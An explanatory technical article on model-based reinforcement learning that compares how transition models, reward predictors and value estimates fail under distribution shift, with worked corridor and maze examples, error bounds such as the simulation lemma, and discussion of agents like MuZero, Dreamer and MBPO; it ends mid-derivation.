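# Which part of a model-based agent fails first under distribution shift: dynamics, reward or value

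## What a model-based agent learns and how it uses each part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. A model-based agent also has a model of the environment, either learned or supplied by its designers, which it can use to predict the consequences of an action without taking it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the environment, meaning that the agent can try an action in the model, return to the same state and try another.

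A model-based agent predicts what situation an action leads to (dynamics), how much immediate reward the action brings (reward), and how much reward to expect in the long run from the new situation (value). The agent learns these predictions from different data, and they can fail separately when conditions change.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot can move left or right along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a pit to the left of A and a charging station to the right of C. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for every other move. The episode ends when it reaches the charger or falls into the pit. Murphy (2024) uses the same layout in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field.

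The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that heads straight for the charger has a return of 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so A and B have a value of 0. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't lower the return, so the robot has no reason to take the shorter route. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end.

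The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, so it depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the dynamics and the reward. If the robot flipped a coin in every cell to decide which way to go, the value of cell B would drop from 0.9 to about 0.38, even though the corridor, the charger and the reward stayed the same.

### What each part learns from

The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the corridor, it learns, for example, that moving right from B leads to C. It learns by ordinary supervised learning on the agent's past steps, with the state that followed each step as the label. In a small world, it is enough to count the share of past attempts at an action that led to each state and use that as the estimated probability. Larger worlds need neural networks, which can generalize between similar states.

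The reward predictor learns from the same records, with the observed reward as its target. Moerland and colleagues count it as part of the model and consider it usually easier to learn than the transitions, because it adds only one number to the prediction.

For the value estimate no such record exists, since a single step never reveals the long-run return. The agent could wait until the episode ends and use the return it actually got. That target is noisy, because it adds up many chance events, and a task without an end never supplies it. The common alternative is bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the update is

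$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where η sets the size of the correction. Let all estimates in the corridor start at zero, with η = 1. On the robot's first walk from A to the charger only the estimate for C changes, to 1. The second walk brings B to 0.9 and the third brings A to 0.81. Errors travel the same way. If the estimate for C stood at 5 by mistake, the next step from B to C would set B to 4.5, and only a step taken from C itself would correct the source.

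Many agents store action values $Q(s,a)$, which are the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Agents learn these values by the same kind of bootstrapping. For either kind of value, the learning target changes as the policy improves, so values that were correct for the old policy go out of date. The dynamics don't depend on the policy, so moving right from B still leads to C however the robot behaves.

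Some agents learn a fourth part, the policy prior, which is a guess at which actions are good, used to guide a search. The agent trains the prior to match the proportion of tries the search gave each action.

### Three ways to use a model

The plainest use is to plan before each action. In model predictive control, a method from engineering, the agent considers many candidate sequences of actions and runs each through the transition model. It scores a sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the state at the end (discounts left out here):

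$$\sum_{h=0}^{d} \hat{R}(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + \hat{V}(s_{t+d+1})$$

The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and plans again. A robot in cell A that looks one step ahead predicts zero reward in both directions, so it can distinguish cell B from the pit only by their estimated values.

Tree search also plans before each action, but it grows a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a version that repeats three stages. During selection, the search walks down from the current state and takes at each node the action with the highest score

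$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average return the search has found so far for the action, $P$ is the policy prior, the $N$ terms count visits to the node and to the action, and $c$ is a factor that changes slowly. Actions with a high prior and few visits get a bonus, which shrinks with every visit. When the search reaches an untried action, the expansion stage begins. The model computes the resulting state and reward, and a neural network supplies a value and a prior for the new leaf. In the backup stage, the search adds the rewards along the path to the leaf's discounted value and updates the averages back up to the root. The agent then chooses its action according to the visit counts at the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

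Murphy explains that the learned prior controls the breadth of the search tree and the learned value estimate controls its depth, because the search uses the value estimate at a leaf instead of playing the game out from there.

A model can also produce training data. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the standard design. After each real step, the simplest version updates its action values from what happened and stores the result in the model. It then samples previously visited state-action pairs, looks up what the model predicts for them, and learns from those predictions as though they were real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes planning in this design as the same update rule applied to generated experience. Researchers call this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement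 Learning* (2025) notes that such agents typically don't use the model when choosing actions. Errors in the model can still affect their behaviour, because they trained their policy and values on its output.

### Four agents

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game, so its transition model is exact. The rules also score the final position as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learns a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a value and a policy prior. The program plays against itself, using tree search for every move. The network learns the value from the final result of each game, without bootstrapping, and the prior from the search's move probabilities. The values still depend on behaviour,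 because the results come from games between copies of the same player.

MuZero, from Schrittwieser and colleagues, runs its tree search entirely on three learned functions instead of the game's rules. The first turns past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers internal to the network. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy prior. AlphaZero's simulator rules out illegal moves throughout the tree, but MuZero gets the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prior having learned to avoid moves that never occur. Its search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

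*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a method in the Dyna family for controlling simulated robots. MBPO trains a group of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state and the reward. For each simulated step, it picks one of the networks at random. The rollouts, or sequences of simulated steps, start from states the robot had actually visited and stop after a few steps. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rollout length grew from 1 to 15 during training, whereas classic Dyna corresponds to a length of 1. Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, then trains a policy and bootstrapped action values on the simulated steps, with 20 to 40 policy updates for every real step.

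Dreamer learns from images as well as simpler inputs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents its third version. A world model compresses each observation into a compact representation and predicts the next representation, the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder has to reconstruct the original input from the representation, so the representation must keep most of what was in the image. The agent imagines 16-step trajectories from stored starting points and trains its policy (the actor) and its value estimate (the critic) on them. When it acts, it samples from the policy without lookahead.

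Dreamer's critic matters more than a 16-step horizon might suggest. The discount factor is 0.997, so in a task that gives the same reward at every step without end, the first 16 steps account for only about 5 percent of the return, and the critic has to estimate the rest. Because the critic's targets contain its own predictions, Hafner and colleagues keep it close to a moving average of its earlier versions, and they also train it, with a smaller weight, on stored real experience. The fourth version of Dreamer relies on the model even more. According to Murphy, it learns a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then refines a policy purely in imagination.

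| Agent | Transition model | Reward | Value estimate | Policy | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given (rules) | Given (rules) | Learned from final results | Learned prior | Tree search |
| MuZero | Learned, in hidden states | Learned | Learned; bootstrapped in Atari | Learned prior | Tree search |
| MBPO | Learned, predicts next state | Learned | Learned by bootstrapping | Learned, acts directly | Short rollouts as training data |
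| Dreamer | Learned, with reconstruction of inputs | Learned | Learned by bootstrapping | Learned, acts directly | Imagined trajectories as training data |

### MuZero's training loss

MuZero trains all its functions together. The procedure takes a stored stretch of play, computes the hidden state at time $t$ from the observations up to then, and steps the dynamics function forward $K$ = 5 times, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares three outputs with their targets:

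$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \,\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the observed reward $u$. The value term compares the predicted value $v$ with a target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari, $z$ is a bootstrapped target, the sum of the next $n$ observed rewards plus the discounted value that the tree search computed $n$ steps later. The policy term compares the prior $p$ with the search's action probabilities $\pi$. The remaining term penalizes large network weights $\theta$.

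The formula has no term for the next state, so MuZero's dynamics function learns only from predicting future rewards, values and policies, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Any error in the value targets therefore affects the transitions MuZero learns as well as its values. MBPO, by contrast, trains its transition model on observed next states.

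MuZero's is a value-equivalent model, one trained to get rewards and values right with no requirement to reproduce observations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make the idea exact. For a policy π, the Bellman operator takes any function $v$ of states and returns the expected immediate reward plus the discounted $v$ of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

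A model is value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if its operator gives the same result as the real environment's for every pairing of a policy with a function. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model meets this condition. Grimm and colleagues therefore study a looser condition, proper value equivalence, which requires only that the model assign each policy in the set its true value function. Many models can satisfy this. For example, a model of the corridor could get the colour of the walls wrong at every step and still satisfy it, because the colour never affects the return.

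"Proper Value Equivalence" proves that if a model gives every deterministic policy the same value as the environment does, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in these values. If the condition leaves out even one policy, the model may assign that policy any value. If that policy is the only optimal one, planning in the model can settle on a worse one.

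## What distribution shift does to each part

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and the conditions it meets later. The term covers anything from a new camera angle to a gap in a dataset, so Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the mechanism that changed. They write the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

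$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation of the state $s$. The factors describe the starting state, the observation, the executed action, the next state and the reward, and a shift occurs when at least one factor changes. A maze with rearranged walls counts as a new starting state. A mirrored camera changes the observations, and rounding a network's outputs can change the executed actions. Obstacles that start to move change the transitions, and a prize that loses its worth changes the rewards. A shift can happen between training and use or during learning. Variation alone is not a shift, so obstacles that have always moved one cell per step are part of the old conditions.

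An agent can withstand one of these changes and fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results on simulated robot-hand tasks. Strong colour changes reduced the success rate of PIE-G, an agent that acts from images, by about 30 percent, and a strong change of camera view reduced it by about 81 percent. For SGQN, another such agent, the reductions were 64 percent for colour and 43 percent for camera view. In their own grid world, Wibowo and colleagues changed one mechanism at a time after 250 episodes of training. Making the obstacles move harmed the algorithm PPO more than any other change, yet DQN recovered best from that change. Neither algorithm has a transition model, so these results show which changes hurt an agent but not which part of a model-based agent fails.

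Wibowo and colleagues don't count a policy update, a gap in the data or a model error as a shift, because the mechanisms behind the data stay the same. A learned component can still face inputs that its training data lacked. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives two causes. A new policy visits different states, and maximizing the expected return itself changes the inputs. A list of shifts that matter for the agent's separate parts therefore has to include those caused by new policies and by the agent's own planner.

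### Bad guesses and outdated estimates

A component can make an extrapolation error, which is a bad guess on an unfamiliar input, or rely on a stale estimate, which was right when the agent learned it but became wrong because the environment or the policy changed. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for cases where a network assigns an unrealistic action value to a state and action missing from its data. Transition models and reward predictors can make the same kind of error. More data from the old conditions can reduce extrapolation errors but can't correct a stale estimate.

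A value estimate can become outdated even at a familiar state, because the true value depends on dynamics, reward and policy together. Suppose an agent is in a maze where reaching the prize earns 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The short route from the start goes through a door and takes three moves, so the start is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to an agent that takes it. The long route takes seven moves, which makes the start worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The agent's input shows its position and the walls, but not whether the door is locked or where the prize is.

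| Change | True function that changed | Learned part that must now be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | None | None, though any part may extrapolate badly |
| Locked door | Transitions, and value as a result | Transition model at the door; value estimate |
| Moved prize | Reward, and value as a result | Reward predictor at the old and new prize cells; value estimate |
| Better policy | Value of the agent's policy | Value estimate |

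In a new layout, walls still block the agent, and it can still move through free cells. An agent that had learned the general rules perfectly would make no mistakes there.

When the door locks, the transition model is wrong only at the door. The stored value of the start, 0.81, is also out of date, although nothing near the start has changed. Its true value is now 0.53 for an agent that goes round and 0 for one that keeps pushing at the door. One failed attempt to get through can be enough to correct the transition model, but one-step bootstrapping has to correct the values one cell at a time, from the door back to the start.

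Suppose instead that the door stays open and the prize moves to a dead end two moves from the start, off both routes. The transition model still predicts every move correctly, but it is wrong about where the episode ends. The correct value of the start rises from 0.81 to 0.9, and the correct value of the cell just before the old prize falls from 1 to 0.73.

Improving the policy makes the value estimate stale even if the environment stays the same. If the agent had always gone the long way, its stored value for the start state would be 0.53. Once it uses the door, the true value under its new policy is 0.81. The transition model isn't stale, but it may have to extrapolate to what lies behind the door. An estimate of the best possible return, rather than the current policy's return, would not go stale in this case.

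The classification depends on what the agent can see. If its input showed the lock, a locked door would be an unfamiliar state, and any failure would come from extrapolating to it. A new layout would make the agent's transition model out of date if its input left out the walls.

Value must be wrong in three of the four cases, while each of the other parts must be wrong in only one. This follows from the definition of value and doesn't show that value errors do the most damage. For example, an agent that has a corrected model and searches all the way to the prize doesn't need the stored value. Averaging several value networks doesn't fix stale values. *GB-DQN* (2025) points out that networks with the same changing target drift together and keep the bias that a change in the environment produced.

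### Shift that the agent causes itself

A planner keeps the candidate with the highest predicted return, so it tends to favour predictions that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is off by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. At least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages 0.55. More candidates make the bias larger. The error can come from a transition model that predicts a gap in a solid wall, a reward model that predicts a reward that isn't there, or a value function that overestimates the state at the end of the path.

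*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for a transition model alone. The planners score a sequence of actions by the distance between the predicted final state and a goal state, with no learned reward or value. The model-simulator gap is the true distance to the goal minus the predicted distance, so a large positive gap means a plan looks better in the model than it is. On 50 unseen maze trajectories, planning by gradient descent kept reducing the predicted distance while the gap grew. The cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences and concentrates on the best, showed practically no gap. Whether a transition model fails can therefore depend on the planner that uses it.

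Retraining the model on the true outcomes of the gradient planner's proposals did not fix the problem, but training it on small worst-case changes to its inputs did. Gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for testing such models, found that prediction error correlated poorly with planning success and that mild visual changes sharply reduced the success of most models. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a bound on the model's error for a planner's first candidates, but the bound no longer applies directly once the planner narrows its search.

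When an agent that can act in the real environment overrates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action and learns from the result. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct its errors this way. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time on the Hopper robot, with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial.

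### Reasons to expect unequal generalization

The transition model and the reward predictor learn from records that stay valid as long as the environment does, whereas the targets of a bootstrapped value estimate move with the policy. If a policy update replaces the next action $a'$ with $a''$, the target changes by

$$\gamma\,[\,Q(s',a'') - Q(s',a')\,]$$

even with the value network held fixed, as *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. The states that the agent visits change as well, but that affects the training data of every part.

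Moving targets also seem to weaken generalization. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured how much an update on one state improves predictions for neighbouring states in three Atari games. When a network learned from the fixed values of an already trained agent, the improvement reached states about ten steps away. With bootstrapping, the effect was more than ten times smaller. Because the networks learned values in both cases, this suggests that the cause is the learning method rather than learning values as such. When the targets relied less on bootstrapping, updates for neighbouring states became more alike. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) proposes that bootstrapped learning fits the jagged parts of the value function first, which produces representations that generalize weakly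 between states. AlphaZero's value network avoids this problem because it learns from final results.

The parts also learn from different amounts of data. Each real step gives the transition model a whole observation to predict and the reward predictor a single number, which in a maze is almost always the same. After thousands of steps, the reward predictor may have only a few examples of the prize.

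Value can also be a more complicated function than the dynamics and reward that produce it. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) construct an environment where the state is a string of bits, each action flips two bits, and only the all-zero string earns a reward. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute both the transitions and the reward. But the agent can reach the reward only from strings with an even number of ones, so computing the optimal value requires telling even from odd, which takes exponentially many gates at fixed depth. Zhu and colleagues also fitted small networks to data from five simulated robot tasks. In every task, the error relative to the size of the target was much larger for the optimal action values than for transitions or rewards. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based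 Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) construct further examples and propose that the model is generally the easiest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal value.

This evidence is about fitting, and only indirectly about shift. Zhu and colleagues measured errors on the trained agent's own trajectories, and the "optimal" values they used as targets were estimates from another algorithm. The order can also reverse, because a game with an elaborate moving background has complicated dynamics even if its values are simple.

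Shared representations make the parts less independent. In MuZero, Dreamer and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the value network reads a hidden state that the transition model produced. If that hidden state is wrong, the value can be wrong too, even if the network would have valued the true state correctly. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that steer towards a goal in such a representation. Under shift, part of the transition model's prediction error was an offset common to all actions, which has the same effect as moving the goal. Correcting that offset alone recovered 91 percent of the planning gain from AdaJEPA, a method that updates the model during use.

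### The objection that value functions generalize too

A value network can also generalize to states it has never met, so it isn't obvious that a transition model should do better. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, answer this objection with a theorem. Suppose the agent knows the reward function and a family of possible deterministic transition rules, and has a set $D$ of recorded steps. It can keep every candidate for the optimal action values that satisfies the Bellman equation on those steps, which gives a set $H_B(D)$. Or it can first discard the transition rules that contradict $D$ and keep only the optimal values of the remaining rules, which gives $H_M(D)$. The theorem states that

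$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

so the detour through a model never leaves more candidates, and for some families it leaves fewer. For example, suppose that either all walls block the agent or all walls let it through. One bump into a wall rules out the second possibility everywhere. The Bellman equation can miss this if the cells on both sides of that wall would have the same value without it, because the recorded step then fits both rules.

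If the family contains every possible transition table, the two sets are equal, because a step in one cell gives no information about any other cell. The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the family and that both methods start with the same prior knowledge, and using neural networks doesn't guarantee either condition.

Young and colleagues then tested the idea in three-by-three mazes. Every agent had complete data from mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts from mazes with two. When the two-wall data covered only the path to the goal, an agent that learned action values directly from the data failed, while agents that trained the same kind of value network on a learned model's predictions succeeded. When the two-wall data covered only a single cell, agents using ten-step rollouts still succeeded, but those using one-step rollouts failed. With no two-wall data, all the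 agents failed, because their rollouts started only from recorded states and so never entered the new layouts. Young and colleagues note that planning with the model at decision time could have helped there. The mazes are tiny and the datasets hand-picked, but in these tests a transition model generalized to a new layout where a value network trained on the same data did not.

The advantage disappeared in an open grid that gave each position an unrelated code. There the model could only memorize, and it fell further behind simple replay of stored steps as the grid grew. In PanFlute, another task, the agent earns a reward only when all the pipe ends are active at once. Some learned models beat the exact model on the harder versions. They wrongly predicted some reward when only some of the pipe ends were active, which probably helped the agent find the full pattern.

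## What it means for one part to break first

A part of an agent can break first in three senses. Its prediction error can be the first to pass some threshold as conditions move away from training. Its error can lose the agent more reward than any other part's error. Or its error can start a causal chain that corrupts the other parts.

In a single failure, a different part can break first in each sense. Suppose a delivery robot that learned on dry floors has to work on increasingly wet ones. Its wheels spin, so its reward predictor, which includes a penalty for energy use, is soon off by 10 percent, but this hardly affects its deliveries. Its value estimate still rates a shortcut past a stairwell as highly as before, so the robot takes the shortcut, skids and falls down the stairs. It had learned those values from simulated steps in which its transition model never predicted a skid. The reward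 predictor degraded first, the error in the value estimate did the most harm, and the transition model was the source of the failure.

Errors can also start in the reward or value part. A wrong reward prediction makes the value estimates wrong through bootstrapping, and in MuZero, wrong value targets distort the learned transitions.

### Errors in different units

Deciding which part degrades first means comparing errors that have different units. A transition error is a distance in metres, pixels or hidden-state units, while reward and value errors are amounts of reward. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the reward and value errors grow tenfold and the transition error stays the same, although the best policy hasn't changed. Using percentages doesn't solve the problem, because adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends also leaves the best policy unchanged, but the same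 absolute error becomes a different percentage.

Hidden states make the comparison even harder, because each network learns its own scale for them. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained a decoder that translates hidden states into positions and angles. They fitted it only on real observations, froze it, and applied it to predicted hidden states as well. On a task with a simulated cube, the transition model added only 0.3 percent of the total error. The rest was already present when they decoded the real next observation, so the total error barely reflected the transition model's accuracy.

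The same disparity affects training. *HarmonyDream* (2023) points out that a world model's loss combines the error on a whole image with the error on a single reward number, and it rescales the losses to the same size so that neither dominates. But equal losses don't imply equal harm. Dividing each part's error by its own error under training conditions removes the units, but it doesn't help much, because a doubled error may be harmless in one part and disastrous in another. A fairer comparison converts every error into the reward the agent could lose because of it.

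### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a standard result that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It converts errors in the reward predictor and the transition model into a limit on how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real environment.

Let $e_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward of any state and action. Let $e_P$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. All values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. For a fixed policy, $V$ is its true value and $V_M$ is the value it would have if the model were the real world. Both satisfy the Bellman equation, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

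$$V(s)-V_M(s) = [\,r(s)-\hat r(s)\,] + \gamma\sum_{s'}[\,P(s'|s)-\hat P(s'|s)\,]\,V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s)\,[\,V(s')-V_M(s')\,]$$

where $r$ and $P$ are averages over the policy's actions. The reward difference is at most $e_R$. The next term is at most $\gamma e_P V_{\max}$, because moving a share $e_P$ of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average value by $e_P V_{\max}$. The last term is at most γ times the largest value error at any state, $D$. So $D \le e_R + \gamma e_P V_{\max} + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

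$$|V(s)-V_M(s)| \le \frac{e_R+\gamma\, e_P V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Some versions, such as the one in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), measure the transition error by the sum of absolute differences in probability. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so those versions have an extra 2 in the denominator.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100. An $e_R$ of 0.01 can then shift the value by 1, while an $e_P$ of 0.01 can shift it by 99. The lemma exaggerates the second figure, however. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that its derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-e_P)^t$ after $t$ steps,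 and obtain the tightest possible bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V(s)-V_M(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}$$

This reduces the 99 to about 50, and the following example reaches that limit. In the real environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it also has a 1 percent chance per step of entering a state with zero reward that it can never leave. With $e_P$ = 0.05, the tight bound on the error is 83. The original lemma's bound is 495, although the error can't be that large when values can't exceed 100.

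Both bounds use the largest error at any state, which a test on familiar data can't reveal. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average transition error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Even large errors in places the policy never visits don't affect this bound. But changing the policy can raise the average error even if the model and the environment stay the same.

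### A planner's score, part by part

The simulation lemma says nothing about a learned value estimate, because $V_M$ is calculated exactly from the model. To include one, consider a planner that scores a sequence of actions by looking $H$ steps ahead and adding the estimated value of the final state. Let $s_h$ be the true states, $\hat s_h$ the predicted ones, and $V$ the true value of the policy the agent follows afterwards. In a deterministic world, the predicted score minus the true score is

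$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,[\,\hat r(\hat s_h,a_h)-r(\hat s_h,a_h)\,] \\
&+\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,[\,r(\hat s_h,a_h)-r(s_h,a_h)\,]+\gamma^H\,[\,V(\hat s_H)-V(s_H)\,] \\
&+\gamma^H\,[\,\hat V(\hat s_H)-V(\hat s_H)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the reward error, the middle line is the effect of wrongly predicted states, and the bottom line is the terminal value error. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, separate the errors similarly, by imagining a world with the true costs but the model's transitions.

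The reward and value errors in this formula are measured at predicted states. If the transition model is wrong, it can lead the planner to states that were absent from the reward and value models' training data, and their errors there will count as reward or value errors. The part with the largest error term is therefore not always the source of the failure.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns 1 at every step, so every state has a value of 100. The first $H$ rewards add up to $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and the terminal value contributes the remaining $100\,\gamma^H$. The table shows how far three separate faults shift the score. The transition model's fault is the 1 percent slip from Lobel and Parr's example, with true rewards and values.

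| Steps ahead ($H$) | Rewards 10% too high | Terminal value 10% too high | Model predicts a 1% slip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 43 |

With a short horizon, the planner depends far more on the value estimate than on the reward predictor. Faults in the two have equal effects when $\gamma^H$ is one half, which happens at a horizon of about 69 steps with the discount used here and about 7 steps with γ = 0.9. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) reports that most planners of this kind look 20 to 30 steps ahead.

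The slip isn't comparable with the other two faults, because a 1 percent chance of a harmless slip wouldn't change the score. It does show how a transition error affects the score through the value estimate. At $H$ = 5, nearly all of the 4.8 comes from the end of the plan, where the model assigns about 5 percent probability to the worthless state, which the agent won't actually reach. The value estimate for that state is correct.

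### How state errors compound

A rollout feeds each predicted state back into the model, so the next prediction starts from a state that is already wrong. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a standard bound on the result. Suppose one prediction is off by at most ε, and the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The error after $k+1$ steps is then at most ε plus $L$ times the error after $k$ steps, which adds up to

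$$\lVert \hat s_k - s_k\rVert \le \epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

With a position error of 1 centimetre per step and $L$ = 0.9, the bound is 4 centimetres after 5 steps and never exceeds 10. If $L$ = 1, it is 5 centimetres after 5 steps and 1 metre after 100. If $L$ = 1.05, it is 5.5 centimetres after 5 steps but 26 metres after 100. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that an $L$ above 1 is normal in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. The bound assumes that ε holds at every state the rollout reaches, but the error of each single prediction may also grow once the rollout enters unfamiliar states.

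Lambert, Pister and Calandra tested how much the environment matters by training neural networks on simulated linear systems of varying stability. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, rose quickly in systems close to instability, and grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. The underlying dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than the type of model did.

How quickly errors compound also depends on the model's design. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models on the same tasks. MoSim's error was low over short horizons but grew exponentially, while the errors of three others grew much less. For a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reduced compounding with layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal activity and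 so limits how far each predicted step can move the state. A model can also avoid feeding its predictions back into itself by predicting the distant state in a single jump, but *Beyond Myopic World Models* notes that the jump may be harder to learn.

### The bound for H-step lookahead

A wrong score matters only through the actions it leads to. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, limit how much return an agent loses by planning with an imperfect model and value estimate. Their method, LOOP, learns values with a model-free algorithm and uses them at the end of planned sequences. If $J^*$ is the best possible return and $J_H$ is the return of the agent that plans $H$ steps ahead, then

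$$J^*-J_H \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C+\frac{e_S}{2}+\gamma^H e_V\right]$$

$$C = e_P\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right)$$

Here $e_V$ is the largest gap between the estimated and optimal values, $e_S$ is the loss from an imperfect search for the best sequence, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The factor of 2 appears because errors can make the chosen sequence look better than it is and the best sequence look worse. Dividing by $1-\gamma^H$ accounts for the same loss recurring in every later stretch of $H$ steps. The bound has no term for reward error because Sikchi and colleagues take the reward function as known. In the corresponding bound of Bhardwaj and colleagues, a reward error of $e_R$ adds $2e_R/(1-\gamma)$.

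With γ = 0.99 and a value error of 10, the value term of the bound alone is 1,980 for one step of lookahead, 388 for 5 steps and 11.5 for 100 steps. No agent can lose more than 100 here, so the bound guarantees nothing at the two shorter horizons. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) had already proved the value part of the bound for an exact model.

One might expect the model term to grow as the value term shrinks, and in the bound of Bhardwaj and colleagues it does. But if $V_{\max}$ equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the sum in $C$ simplifies, and the model's share of the LOOP bound becomes

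$$\frac{2\gamma\, e_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

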